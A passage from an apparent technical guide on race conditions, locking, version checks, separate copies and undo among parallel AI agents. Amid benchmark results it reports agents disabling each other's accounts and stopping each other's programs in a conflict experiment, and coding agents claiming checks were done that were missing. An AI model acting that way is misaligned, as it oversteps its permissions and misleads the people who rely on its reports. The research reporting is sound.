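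This kind of control normally assumes that the agent knows immediately when a step ends. An agent that checks on A3 every ten minutes could find out almost ten minutes late and miss the five-minute limit. A reviewer therefore has to add the time between checks and the model's reasoning time to the step's duration.

### Leases that run out

The pause in customer writes is a lease, a lock or permission that expires automatically after a set time. The time limit protects customers if A crashes, but a slow subagent's lease can expire without the subagent detecting it.

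Suppose A starts the pause and the table change at 14:01, and the change takes 25 minutes. The pause ends at 14:21, and customers start making changes again while A3 is still running. A's record still contains the message from 14:01 confirming the pause. One-time login codes also expire, and none of the ten browser agents in the DynWeb tests noticed in time.

A could renew the pause before it ends. The model can't do this while it is waiting for A3 to return, so a separate program would have to. But if that program always renewed the pause, the pause would continue even after A had crashed, which the time limit is meant to prevent. The program should renew the pause only while it detects progress on the table change, and only up to some maximum.

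It is also safer for the holder to count from when it sent the request. If the reply confirming a 20-minute lease takes two minutes to arrive, a holder that starts counting when it reads the reply will overestimate its remaining time by up to two minutes.

Even a careful holder can stall just after checking that it still has time left. A fencing token protects against this. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it also gives out a number, one higher than the last. The holder sends its number with every request to the database, and the database refuses any request whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. It might work like this:

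1. A receives a lease with the number 7, then stalls.
2. The lease runs out, and the main agent starts a replacement, C.
3. C receives a lease with the number 8 and reads the table.
4. A recovers and tries to write with the number 7. The database refuses.

The database has to record the numbers on reads as well as writes. Otherwise, it would accept A's write in step 4, because C had not written anything yet, and C would keep working from what it read before the change.

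For the shop's own plan, the database would also have to reject A's remaining writes once the pause ended, since customers' requests don't carry numbers. The table change would then fail at 14:21, and A would have to undo any part that had already taken effect, but the change wouldn't overwrite what customers had just entered. A similar rule could have prevented the DynamoDB outage, in which a slow program replaced a newer plan with an old one. The system holding the addresses would have had to reject any plan older than the latest it had applied.

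Fencing works only if the system that receives the request checks the number. A lock service can give an agent a number before the agent sends an email, but mail servers don't check such numbers.

### Waiting without end

In a deadlock, participants wait for each other in a circle, as A and B could if their waits were badly chosen. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they all wait forever for the fork on their right.

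*DPBench* and another 2026 study used this problem to test language models. When five agents in *DPBench* chose at the same time, they deadlocked in 90% of runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77% with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Philosophers who acted at random deadlocked in only 13%. Agents with the same model and instructions tend to make the same choice, which in this problem can cause deadlock.

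A small team isn't necessarily safer than a large one. With ten philosophers, the deadlock rate for Gemini fell to 10%. With more agents, there are more chances for one to break the pattern, but that alone would explain only a small drop. If five agents all follow the pattern 90% of the time, ten independent agents would all do so about 81% of the time. *DPBench* suggests that the rate also fell because in a larger group a philosopher can put down a fork without immediately causing a shortage on the other side.

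*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) also used five philosophers. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B model deadlocked in 87–90% of runs, with or without extra training, while four closed models stayed below 54%. Agents could score high even in runs where nobody ate. To detect a deadlock, an operator should therefore measure finished work, such as meals eaten or tables changed.

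In *DPBench*, letting the agents talk over several rounds brought the deadlock rate close to zero, as did instructions that gave them different roles or a fixed order for picking up forks. Of these, only a fixed order can be proved to prevent deadlock. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first, anyone holding one fork and waiting for another is waiting for a higher number. A deadlock would require a circle of philosophers, each waiting for a fork held by the next, but the fork numbers can't keep rising around a circle and return to the first. The proof holds only if every agent follows the rule, so software should enforce it.

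A time limit on waiting also ends a deadlock, but if all the philosophers put down their forks at the same moment and try again together, they can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Waiting a random time before retrying usually prevents this. A philosopher can safely give up a fork because holding it changes nothing, but a subagent that gives up its lock halfway through changing a table leaves the table half-changed for the next subagent.

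## Several agents changing the same files, records or systems

Two subagents can interfere with each other only through something they share, and only if at least one of them writes to it. Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, turned this idea into a test of whether two parts of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. For each part, list everything it reads (R) and everything it writes (W). Parts 1 and 2 are safe to run in parallel if these three overlaps are all empty:

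- R1 ∩ W2, the items that part 1 reads and part 2 writes
- W1 ∩ R2, the items that part 1 writes and part 2 reads
- W1 ∩ W2, the items that both parts write

The test works for parts of any size. Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes combine the lists for individual actions to get the lists for a whole activity. The shop's plan fails the test because subagent A reads last night's backup and subagent B deletes it.

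Database researchers use almost the same definition. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines two actions as conflicting if they belong to different transactions and touch the same item, and at least one is a write. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, and an item can be a row, a whole table or a message in a queue.

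Conflicts aren't always harmful. For example, two atomic additions to the complaints count conflict, but the total is right in either order. Bernstein's conditions can therefore show that a plan is safe, but a plan that fails them may still be safe and needs a closer look.

An agent's lists are also hard to draw up, because it chooses what to read as it goes and may search every file in a project to find one function. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that tried to reconstruct agents' reads from their network traffic. In one set of coding tasks, 74% of the reads didn't appear in that traffic.

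### Lost updates, stale reads and write skew

A lost update occurs when a writer working from an older copy overwrites another writer's change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents open the same version of utils.py. One speeds up a function and the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file. If each saves the whole file, the later save erases the earlier agent's work, and neither agent gets an error. A lost update also left the complaints file at 1 instead of 2.

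A stale read can do harm even if no agent overwrites another's work. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, agent A reads service addresses from a configuration file, then writes a program that uses those addresses. While A is working, agent B changes the addresses in the file. A's program then calls the old addresses, even though A and B wrote to different files.

Write skew occurs when two agents read the same information and then change different parts of it, so that together they break a rule each had checked. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) illustrates it with a rule that at least one doctor must be on call. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only two on call, and a separate agent handles each one's request for the night off. Each agent checks the list, finds two doctors and removes its own doctor. If both check before either makes a change,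 nobody is left on call. That happens in four of the six possible orders of the two checks and two removals.

A database doesn't necessarily prevent this. Many databases offer snapshot isolation, in which each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. If two overlapping transactions change the same record, the database rejects one of them. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) explains that this prevents lost updates but still allows results that could not occur if the transactions ran one at a time. Alice's and Bob's entries are different records, so the database would accept both changes.

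Amazon's Aurora DSQL database currently offers only snapshot isolation. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), its developers help customers design their tables so that two transactions that would together break a business rule must change the same record. In the doctors example, this could be a single record of how many doctors are on call, which both agents would have to reduce.

### Serializability

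Either agent alone would have followed the on-call rule, so the simplest way to define a correct result is to compare it with what the agents would have done separately. A run is serializable if it has the same result as running the parallel activities one after another in some order. Ports and Grittner explain that this standard is useful because if each transaction does the right thing when it runs alone, it also does so in any serializable mixture with others.

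You can test a run by drawing an arrow for each pair of conflicting actions, from the agent that acted first to the agent that acted second. An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any equivalent sequence. If the arrows form a loop, no such sequence exists. In the doctors example, Alice's agent read Bob's entry before Bob's agent changed it, which gives an arrow from Alice's agent to Bob's. Bob's agent also read Alice's entry before Alice's agent changed it, which gives an arrow back and completes a loop.

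The configuration example has only one arrow, from A to B. Its result is the same as if A had finished before B started, because B would still have changed the addresses without updating A's program. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure of isolation, but the run meets their definition of isolation, which is equivalence to some serial order. The run would violate that definition if B had looked for programs that used the old addresses, but just before A saved its program. Either agent could then have gone first without causing an error, and only the interleaving would have caused one.

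By the same reasoning, if B deletes the shop's backup between A1 and A4 and the table change succeeds, the run is serializable, with A before B. If the change fails and A tries to restore the table, A looks for the backup after B has deleted it. This adds an arrow from B to A and completes the loop. The shop ends up with a damaged table and no backup, which neither order would have produced. Testing the logs for serializability would therefore reveal the problem only after a change had failed and A had needed the missing backup.

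Serializability also doesn't determine which order is right. In the earlier example, where one subagent marks a complaint "open" and another marks it "closed", either final value is serializable.

Some faults need three participants. Ports and Grittner describe a business that groups its receipts into daily batches. Adapted to agents, it could go like this:

1. A receipts agent reads the current batch number, 12.
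2. A closing agent changes the current batch number to 13.
3. A reporting agent adds up batch 12, which is now closed.
4. The receipts agent saves its receipt under batch 12.

The reported total is now too low, although nobody should be able to change a closed batch after the report. Without the reporting agent, which changes nothing itself, the run would be serializable, with the receipt first and the closing second. A reviewer can still find the fault by comparing pairs of steps, but has to follow the arrows through all three agents to complete the loop.

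Ports and Grittner warn that such faults usually corrupt data silently. People often discover the bad data much later and can't reproduce the error. Grittner worked for Wisconsin's court system, which had hundreds of database tables, more than 20 full-time programmers and data such as the status of arrest warrants. The court system could not feasibly check how all its transactions might interact and keep that analysis up to date.

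### A repair and a trial release

Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar fault between two agents on a live cluster managed with Kubernetes, software that runs and manages programs across a group of machines. Each service on the cluster runs from an image, a packaged copy of its program. A faulty update had left three services (geo, profile and reservation) on the wrong image. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the right image.

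Agent B's instructions were to look up geo's current image and create a canary from it. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic. The two agents ran at the same time.

| Time | What happened | What the agent knew afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The faulty update was in place | |
| Before 4.5 seconds | A listed the services | A knew of three to repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B read geo's image | B had the name of the bad image |
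| 6.1 seconds | B created the canary from that image | A's list didn't include the canary |
| 8.2 seconds | A repaired the three services | B still had the name of the bad image |

Both agents reported success. The canary was on the bad image but wasn't running yet, so it would trigger no alarm until someone sent it customer traffic.

Neither order of running the agents separately gives this result. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary in its list and repaired it with the others. With A's repairs as one step, there are four steps and six possible orders:

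| Order | Image on the canary |
|---|---|
| A lists, A repairs, B reads, B creates | Good |
| B reads, B creates, A lists, A repairs | Good |
| A lists, B reads, B creates, A repairs (the recorded run) | Bad |
| A lists, B reads, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, A repairs, B creates | Bad |
| B reads, A lists, B creates, A repairs | Bad |

Running the agents together saved time. The uncoordinated run took 31.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds for running them one after the other.

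Lyu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since each step was right when the agent took it. The canary appeared in A's final check after its repairs, but A decided that the canary was outside the incident it had been asked to fix. A more thorough agent might have asked why a new service was using the bad image. If B had instead created the canary after that check, even a more capable model would have had no chance to notice it.

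The case also doesn't show how often this happens, because Lyu and colleagues took A's task from an existing test of agents and wrote B's task so that the two would interfere.

### Why separate things to write were not enough

A common way to keep parallel agents apart is to give each one its own files to change. According to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code does this by instructing agents in a team to work on separate sets of files. The agents on the cluster already followed this rule in the recorded run, since A changed three existing services and B only created a new one.

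The rule enforces only one of Bernstein's three conditions, that the agents don't write the same thing. It doesn't cover what they read. B read geo's image, which A later changed. A read the list of all services, and B later added to it. These overlaps give one arrow from B to A and another from A to B, which form a loop, as in the doctors example.

The overlap involving A's list is harder to prevent because the canary didn't exist when A made the list, so A couldn't have reserved it. Berenson and colleagues call this fault a phantom, in which one transaction reads everything that meets a condition and another then creates something new that meets it. To prevent it, A would have to reserve the condition itself ("any service on this cluster"), which would also stop B from creating an unrelated service.

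Strict ownership could even have made things worse. When B goes first, the result is right only because A repairs B's canary. A rule against touching another agent's services would have prevented this, and every order in which B reads the image before the repair would have ended badly.

Dividing up work helps when agents mostly read. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared what they found on a forum. Finding a flaw doesn't change the code, so one agent's work could hardly invalidate another's. Agents running the Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws this way.

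### How common these failures are

Nobody has a good figure for how often agents fail because of conflicts like these. As Yang and colleagues point out, most tests report only the share of tasks that succeed, so a failure caused by a stale read looks the same as one caused by poor reasoning.

Yang and colleagues instead assign concurrency causes to failures that other researchers have counted. Their figures for premature and inconsistent answers come from *Silo-Bench*, described earlier. They also attribute "inter-agent misalignment", which they put at 36.9% of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. That figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the study of about 1,600 records mentioned earlier in connection with agents that stop too soon. Its classification of failures is known as MAST.

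MAST doesn't support such a direct link. In its latest version, the kinds of failure under "inter-agent misalignment" add up to about 32%. The largest, at about 13%, is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which a single agent can do just as easily. Others include drifting from the task and failing to ask for clarification. Lyu and colleagues also cite MAST and say that the category includes agents acting on the same resource without knowing about each other, but none of MAST's 14 kinds of failure is simultaneous access. Some of the records may contain stale reads, but we can't tell how many from the categories.

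*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks their reference solutions changed overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy and could message the other. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

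Pairs of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent brought another feature that could fail. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 57% of three-agent runs and 47% of four-agent runs would have succeeded. The actual rates were lower, so something about the larger teams made each feature harder to complete.

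Messaging each other helped the agents avoid changing the same lines, but did not significantly raise their success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Two agents could agree on exactly which lines each would edit and merge their changes without conflict, but still produce a program that didn't work because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

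These are not races like those on the cluster. The agents had separate copies, so neither could overwrite the other's files partway through, and the order of their edits did not affect the merge. But neither could see the other's code, whereas a single agent adding the features in turn can see the first while writing the second. The gap between pairs and single agents therefore combines the disadvantage of working from an old copy with that of having to communicate.

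### Larger teams and newer models

The models in *CooperBench* date from 2025. Anthropic tested more recent ones in August 2026 by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. Agents proposed changes to the main version by opening pull requests, which someone then merged or left out.

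Teams merged a smaller share of their proposals as they grew. The share fell most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose agents often opened conflicting proposals and then abandoned them. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, but closed few of them. A new proposal appeared every 44 to 49 seconds on average, so the main version could easily change while an agent was still preparing its proposal.

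The more agents there are, the more likely each change is to conflict with another. Suppose that each agent has one change ready, and that any two changes have a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of the rest. In a team of 10, the chance that a given change conflicts with none of the other nine is 0.99^9, or about 91%. In a team of 80, the chance of no conflict falls to 0.99^79, or about 45%.

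Newer models did better. Teams of Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share while also working on each other's files. Telling the agents which kinds of teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference.

The share of merged proposals is a limited measure of coordination. Agents that keep to separate files avoid merge conflicts, but as the cluster showed, they can still rely on something another agent has changed. It's unclear from the games' quality whether that happened here, because all the games were poor, which Anthropic attributes largely to the models' lack of taste in game design.

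### Why identical agents collide

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at once. Eighteen of them decided to create a branch (a separate line of changes in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". A repository can hold only one branch with a given name, so agents that pick the same name have to choose another name or share the branch.

People would probably have spread their choices more widely. If an agent picks option 1 with probability p1, option 2 with probability p2 and so on, the chance that two agents independently pick the same option is

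p1² + p2² + p3² + ...

If two agents independently choose from 1,000 equally likely names, the chance that they choose the same one is 0.1%. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would clash. But if each agent has a 60% chance of choosing one particular name, every pair has at least a 36% chance of clashing. The 18 agents that chose "mvp-game-loop" formed 153 clashing pairs.

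The agents didn't need to influence each other for this to happen. As in the dining philosophers tests, copies of a model with similar instructions tended to make the same choice, but here they did so even when they had many options. Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". Two copies of a model may differ only in the text they have been given, whereas people also differ in background and habits.

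This similarity also affects timing. Suppose two agents each spend 10 seconds between reading a shared file and writing to it. If each starts at a random moment within the same hour, the chance that these gaps overlap is about 0.6%. If the main agent starts both at once with the same instructions, both may read the file in their first step and think for about the same length of time, in which case the gaps will almost certainly overlap.

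Similar agents can also respond to a shortage in the same way and make it worse. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending requests more often makes sense for one agent competing with slower ones, but no agent gains when they all do it.

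Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But a main agent that starts ten subagents with nearly the same instructions nearly recreates the experiment.

### Races, reasoning and communication

Many researchers would explain these failures without mentioning race conditions. Cemri and colleagues blame the systems' design and the agents' weak "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and intend. *ToMAS* (2026) similarly argues that agents often exchange messages successfully but then fail to combine what they have learned.

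*CooperBench* has the best direct evidence for this view. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan, then works as if the partner's code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it done, but the check is missing |
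| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

In the first two examples, either the information an agent needed had arrived or the agent failed to do what it had promised, so better control over the order of steps wouldn't have helped. However, the researchers' categories describe the agents' abilities, so a failure caused by a late message or an outdated copy would also be counted under one of them. Fifty runs are also too few for precise percentages.

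Another Anthropic experiment shows that groups of agents can fail even when the only shared thing they change is their own discussion. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

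Agents can also have goals that no order of steps would satisfy. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about the others. Whichever agent went last would undo the work of the other two. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and stopping each other's programs. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5 the agents agreed to a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A lock would only have determined which agent got its way, so someone needed to decide which language to use.

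Yang and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, whatever the model. Anthropic's results only partly support this. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their changes, but the differences between models show that an agent's choices strongly affect how often conflicts occur. A model can choose which files to work on and when to talk to other agents, although it can't account for changes it has no way to detect.

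Experiments that change only the timing are better evidence than reclassified failures. In the group-order experiments described earlier, blocking orders while messages were unread made the same model respect the request far more often, but not always. This suggests that late information and poor use of information both contributed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows one failure to have several labels because its causes can interact. On the cluster, for instance, the interleaving put the canary on the bad image, and A left it there when it decided to ignore what it found in its final check.

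## Locks, version checks, separate copies and undo

Database designers worked out decades ago how to stop parallel transactions from interfering. Their methods suit transactions that take milliseconds and are easy to repeat. An agent's task can take minutes or hours, and repeating it means paying for the model's reasoning again. The old methods still prevent lost updates and stale reads, but the waiting and repeated work can cancel out all the gains from running agents in parallel.

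### Locks that last as long as the reasoning

The standard way to use locks in a database is two-phase locking, in which a transaction first collects locks and then releases them. Its usual strict form has four rules:

1. Before reading an item, take a shared lock on it. Any number of transactions can hold shared locks on the same item.
2. Before writing an item, take an exclusive lock, which rules out all other locks on that item.
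3. If another transaction holds a conflicting lock, wait.
4. Keep every lock until the whole transaction is over.

If all transactions follow these rules and the locks cover everything they read, every run is serializable. In the shop's plan, A would take a shared lock on last night's backup at A1 and keep it until after A5. B would need an exclusive lock for B2, so it could delete the backup only before A1 or after A5. The locks would allow seven of the 21 orders, all safe, but would also rule out five other safe orders, in which B2 runs between A4 and A5.

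The main drawback of locks is waiting. Suppose ten agents need to update one file, and each holds its lock for five minutes while it reasons. The last agent waits 45 minutes. With database transactions of five milliseconds each, the last would wait 45 milliseconds. Agents also tend to read widely, so they lock many items they never use. Yang and colleagues point out that smaller locks, on functions instead of files, allow more parallel work but need more bookkeeping.

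Locking can also cause deadlocks. In the complaints example, each subagent takes a shared lock to read the count and then needs an exclusive lock to write it. If both have read the count, neither can get an exclusive lock, because the other still holds a shared one. The four orders that used to give the wrong total now end in deadlock. A database breaks the deadlock by choosing one transaction, undoing its work and starting it again, and the total is then correct. Taking the exclusive lock before reading would avoid the problem, but an agent reading a file often doesn't know yet whether it will change it.

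Models are also unreliable at managing locks. ZenML, summarising the coding company Cursor's experience, describes agents that failed while holding locks, asked for locks they already had, or wrote without taking one. Having software take and release the locks automatically is safer.

The database company Chroma changed what happens to the victim. Escriva explains in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that Chroma's agents build a shared wiki from batches of company data, and each batch can take several minutes. An agent locks a page when it first reads it. If an older batch needs a page that a younger one has locked, the younger one has to give it up, but a younger batch that needs an older one's page has to wait. Because only younger batches wait for older ones, the waits can't form a circle.

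An agent that loses a page has to try again, but the pages it has already finished stay in the wiki. Escriva reasons that a correct fact doesn't become wrong just because the agent that added it had to stop. The drawback is that the wiki can contain only part of a batch's changes. That is acceptable for a collection of facts, but not for a bank transfer that has taken money from one account and not yet added it to the other.

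### Version checks that discard work

Optimistic concurrency control avoids waiting by checking for conflicts at the end. A transaction records the version of everything it reads and keeps its own changes private. When the transaction finishes, the database checks whether any of those versions has changed. If none has, it publishes all the changes at once. Otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again.

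The amount of repeated work depends heavily on how long the task takes. Suppose something an agent has read changes once every 30 minutes on average. The formula used earlier for repeated reviews gives about 1.9 attempts, or 39 minutes of work, for a 20-minute task. A one-hour task takes about 7.4 attempts, or most of a working day. A five-millisecond transaction would almost never need a second attempt.

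Optimistic control also needs a private place to hold changes until they are checked. In the shop, A3 alters a live table, so a check at the end of A's list would reveal the missing backup only after that dangerous step was done.

Many systems use a simpler version check that covers only the item being written. If both subagents read version 7 of the complaints file, the first write creates version 8 and the system rejects the second, which prevents the lost update. But the check doesn't catch changes to anything else the agent read, so it wouldn't have kept a doctor on call in the earlier example.

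Software should keep the version number, because models sometimes copy it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. When the check used the number in the model's own proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of cases. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. If another change happened to raise the record's version to that number, the check passed. When the check used the number that software had recorded at the time of the read, no unsafe writes got through.

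Version checks have an advantage over Zheng and colleagues' condition checks when nobody has foreseen the danger. The condition checks looked better earlier because they blocked no harmless changes, but they missed five dangers. The version check caught three of these simply because the record had changed. It missed the other two because they involved changes in a different table, which left the record's version the same.

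One of those two was the deletion of a file that another job had just started to use. Zheng and colleagues first tried making the delete command check whether another job referred to the file. This worked when the other job had already saved its reference, but failed in all 100 trials where the job was still saving it as the deletion began. They then made both programs lock the file's record first, and no unsafe deletions occurred. The lock raised the typical time for a deletion from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. The delay was small because the software took the lock only after the model had finished reasoning.

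The wording of a rejection affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 1,839 blocked actions where trying again would never have been safe:

| What the model learned | Models that tried again anyway |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
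| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The check would block these repeat attempts too, so the better message mainly saves time and money.

### Finding out what an agent has read

A full optimistic check needs a list of everything the agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that builds this list from agents' ordinary web requests. The server records each item an agent fetches, along with its version. When the agent tries to save a change, the server rejects it if any other item on the list has changed. In a test where four agents planned data systems together, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on something out of date when this check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

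A model can keep using something long after fetching it, because the text stays in its context. In one set of coding tasks, only 26.1% of reads were visible as requests within a single step, hence the previous section's figure of 74% invisible reads. Keeping the list of fetched items for the whole session covered 99.8% of the items that agents reported using.

Those reports are not very reliable, however. Khan had judges examine 400 cases from agents running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. Language models acting as judges concluded that 32% of the items the agents said they had used had played no part in their work. A human judge put the figure at 49%. For a conflict check, listing too much is safer than listing too little, because it causes unnecessary restarts rather than missed conflicts. But each unnecessary restart can waste minutes of reasoning.

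Searching the agents' text for item names found only about 7% of what the agents had reported. Asking another model to work out what an agent had used found 59% to 77%, depending on the model.

Even a perfect check may not improve the result. In 600 runs where each agent wrote only to its own item, the final results were coherent whether or not the agents had read up-to-date information. When several agents wrote to one shared document, the check made the results slightly worse, with contradictions in all the documents, compared with 85.6% without it. The check saved every agent's contribution, even when the contributions conflicted. Without it, agents overwrote much of each other's work, which removed some of the contradictions.

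Clients can also need many retries. In one stress test, 32 clients competed to change a single item, and a client needed up to 28 retries for a 95% chance of success. That many retries is tolerable for a fast program, but not for an agent that has to reason again each time.

### Separate copies, merged later

Developers usually avoid these conflicts by working in separate copies of the code and merging them later with Git, a program that tracks versions. *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows with a small experiment that separate copies matter even when agents work on different files. In Git, the "add" command puts a file on a waiting list, and the "commit" command saves everything on that list. Agents sharing a folder share one list, so one agent's commit can include a file that another has just added.

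Mikhalev ran two scripts that each repeatedly added and committed new files in the same folder. With no pause between the steps, 19 of 382 commits included the other script's file. With a pause of 200 milliseconds, all 333 did. In a longer run of 2,000 attempts without a pause, four files ended up in no commit. Neither problem occurred when each script had its own copy of the folder, which Git calls a worktree.

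These scripts ran in sync, so agents that start at different times would collide less often. But an agent that makes the two steps as separate tool calls will usually pause between them for much longer than 200 milliseconds. Combining the steps into one tool would shorten that gap, but using separate folders removes it.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested separate copies with a system called CAID. A manager agent works out how the parts of a program depend on each other and divides the work among several "engineer" agents. Each engineer works in its own copy and runs tests before submitting its changes, which the manager merges one at a time. If a merge fails, the engineer that submitted the change has to fix it. For comparison, Geng and Neubig had the engineers share one folder, with the manager assigning them different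 files and warning them not to interfere with each other.

| Arrangement, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reproducing research papers | Building Python libraries |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents sharing a folder | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents with separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Sharing a folder did the most harm when the agents had to reproduce a paper, probably because the manager had no existing file structure to divide up. The library tasks came with a skeleton and tests, so the manager could more easily keep the engineers' work separate.

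The comparison between shared and separate folders is reasonably fair, because the teams did similar amounts of work on the paper tasks, averaging 190 and 168 steps. The single agent did worse and averaged only 67 steps, but raising its limit from 100 to 200 steps did not improve its score on the papers.

Separate copies didn't save time. On the papers, the team cost about twice as much as the single agent and took 15% longer. On the libraries, it cost more than four times as much and took more than twice as long. The engineers worked in parallel, but the merges still happened one by one, each after a round of testing. Adding engineers helped only up to a point, and on the libraries eight did worse than four.

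### Clean merges that still break things

Git merges by comparing lines, so it can't detect that two changes contradict each other if they are in different places. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of write skew in code. One agent finds that nothing refers to a setting and removes its definition. Another sees the definition and adds a reference to it. They edit different files, so their changes merge without warning, but the program now refers to a setting that isn't defined.

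Tests often catch a fault like this, but not always. In a variant that Mraz and colleagues describe, two agents write to the same test file and the merge keeps only part of their work. The tests still pass because they no longer check what one of the agents intended.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) stores code in a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a format in which simultaneous edits always combine into the same text, whatever order they arrive in. No merge failed in 600 runs, half of them with parallel agents. But an inspection of 60 runs suggested that 5–10% contained conflicts in meaning, such as two definitions of the same thing. Pugachev also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Any average of those two rates would be at least 20%, so the inspection is good evidence that such conflicts occur, but not of how often.

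Line-by-line merging works even worse for prose, where a small change of emphasis can mean rewriting a whole paragraph. Chroma used Git in an early version of its wiki, and Escriva reports that Git discarded more finished work than anything else the company tried.

An alternative is to identify which tasks depend on others and make only those wait. Mraz and colleagues tried this on a change to Django, a widely used web framework. When agents worked in parallel in the order set by a human-written plan, they finished about 40% faster than when they worked one at a time, but the result was broken. The researchers then gave the failed plan to a planner agent, which identified the missing dependencies. The new plan produced working code and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. However, the researchers tested only this one task, running it five times, and the planner needed a failed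 run to identify what was missing.

Separate copies don't help with systems that exist only once. Agents can't each take a copy of a running shop, including its customers, and merge the copies afterwards. Agent A could build the new customer table as a copy and swap it in at the end, which would keep unfinished changes out of the live table. But the shop would still have to transfer every change customers made to the old table in the meantime.

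### Undoing a step that has already taken effect

If an agent has to change a live system directly, the remaining option is to reverse the change afterwards. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic way to do this, called a saga. It divides a long task into short transactions, each with a compensation that reverses it. If the fourth transaction fails, the system runs the compensations for the third, second and first, in that order. The saga doesn't hold locks between transactions, so other work can proceed.

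The shop's plan has these compensations:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| A2: pause customer writes | Resume customer writes |
| A3: change the table | Restore the table from last night's backup |
| B2: delete last night's backup | None |

A3's compensation depends on the file that B2 deletes. Compensations read and write just as other steps do, so Bernstein's test for whether two activities can safely run in parallel needs to include them.

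A compensation rarely puts everything back as it was. Restoring last night's backup would also remove any changes customers made that morning, unless the shop had kept a separate record of them. Because a saga doesn't hold locks, other people may also act on a change before the agent reverses it.

An undo can also cause a lost update. Suppose agent A raises a credit limit from £100 to £200, and agent B then raises it to £300. If A's task fails and its compensation restores the limit to £100, B's change disappears. A version check on the compensation would catch this, but someone would still have to decide what the limit should be. Mraz and colleagues treat this as a general problem, since reversing one agent's work shouldn't reverse what another has done. They propose recording which tasks have used each result, so that when software reverses a task, it can also reverse the tasks that used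 its result and leave the rest alone.

Undoing an action often requires preparation beforehand. If an agent deletes a database, no one can restore it unless someone saved a copy first. In CoAgent, the system by Lyu and colleagues described below, every tool that changes something has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it.

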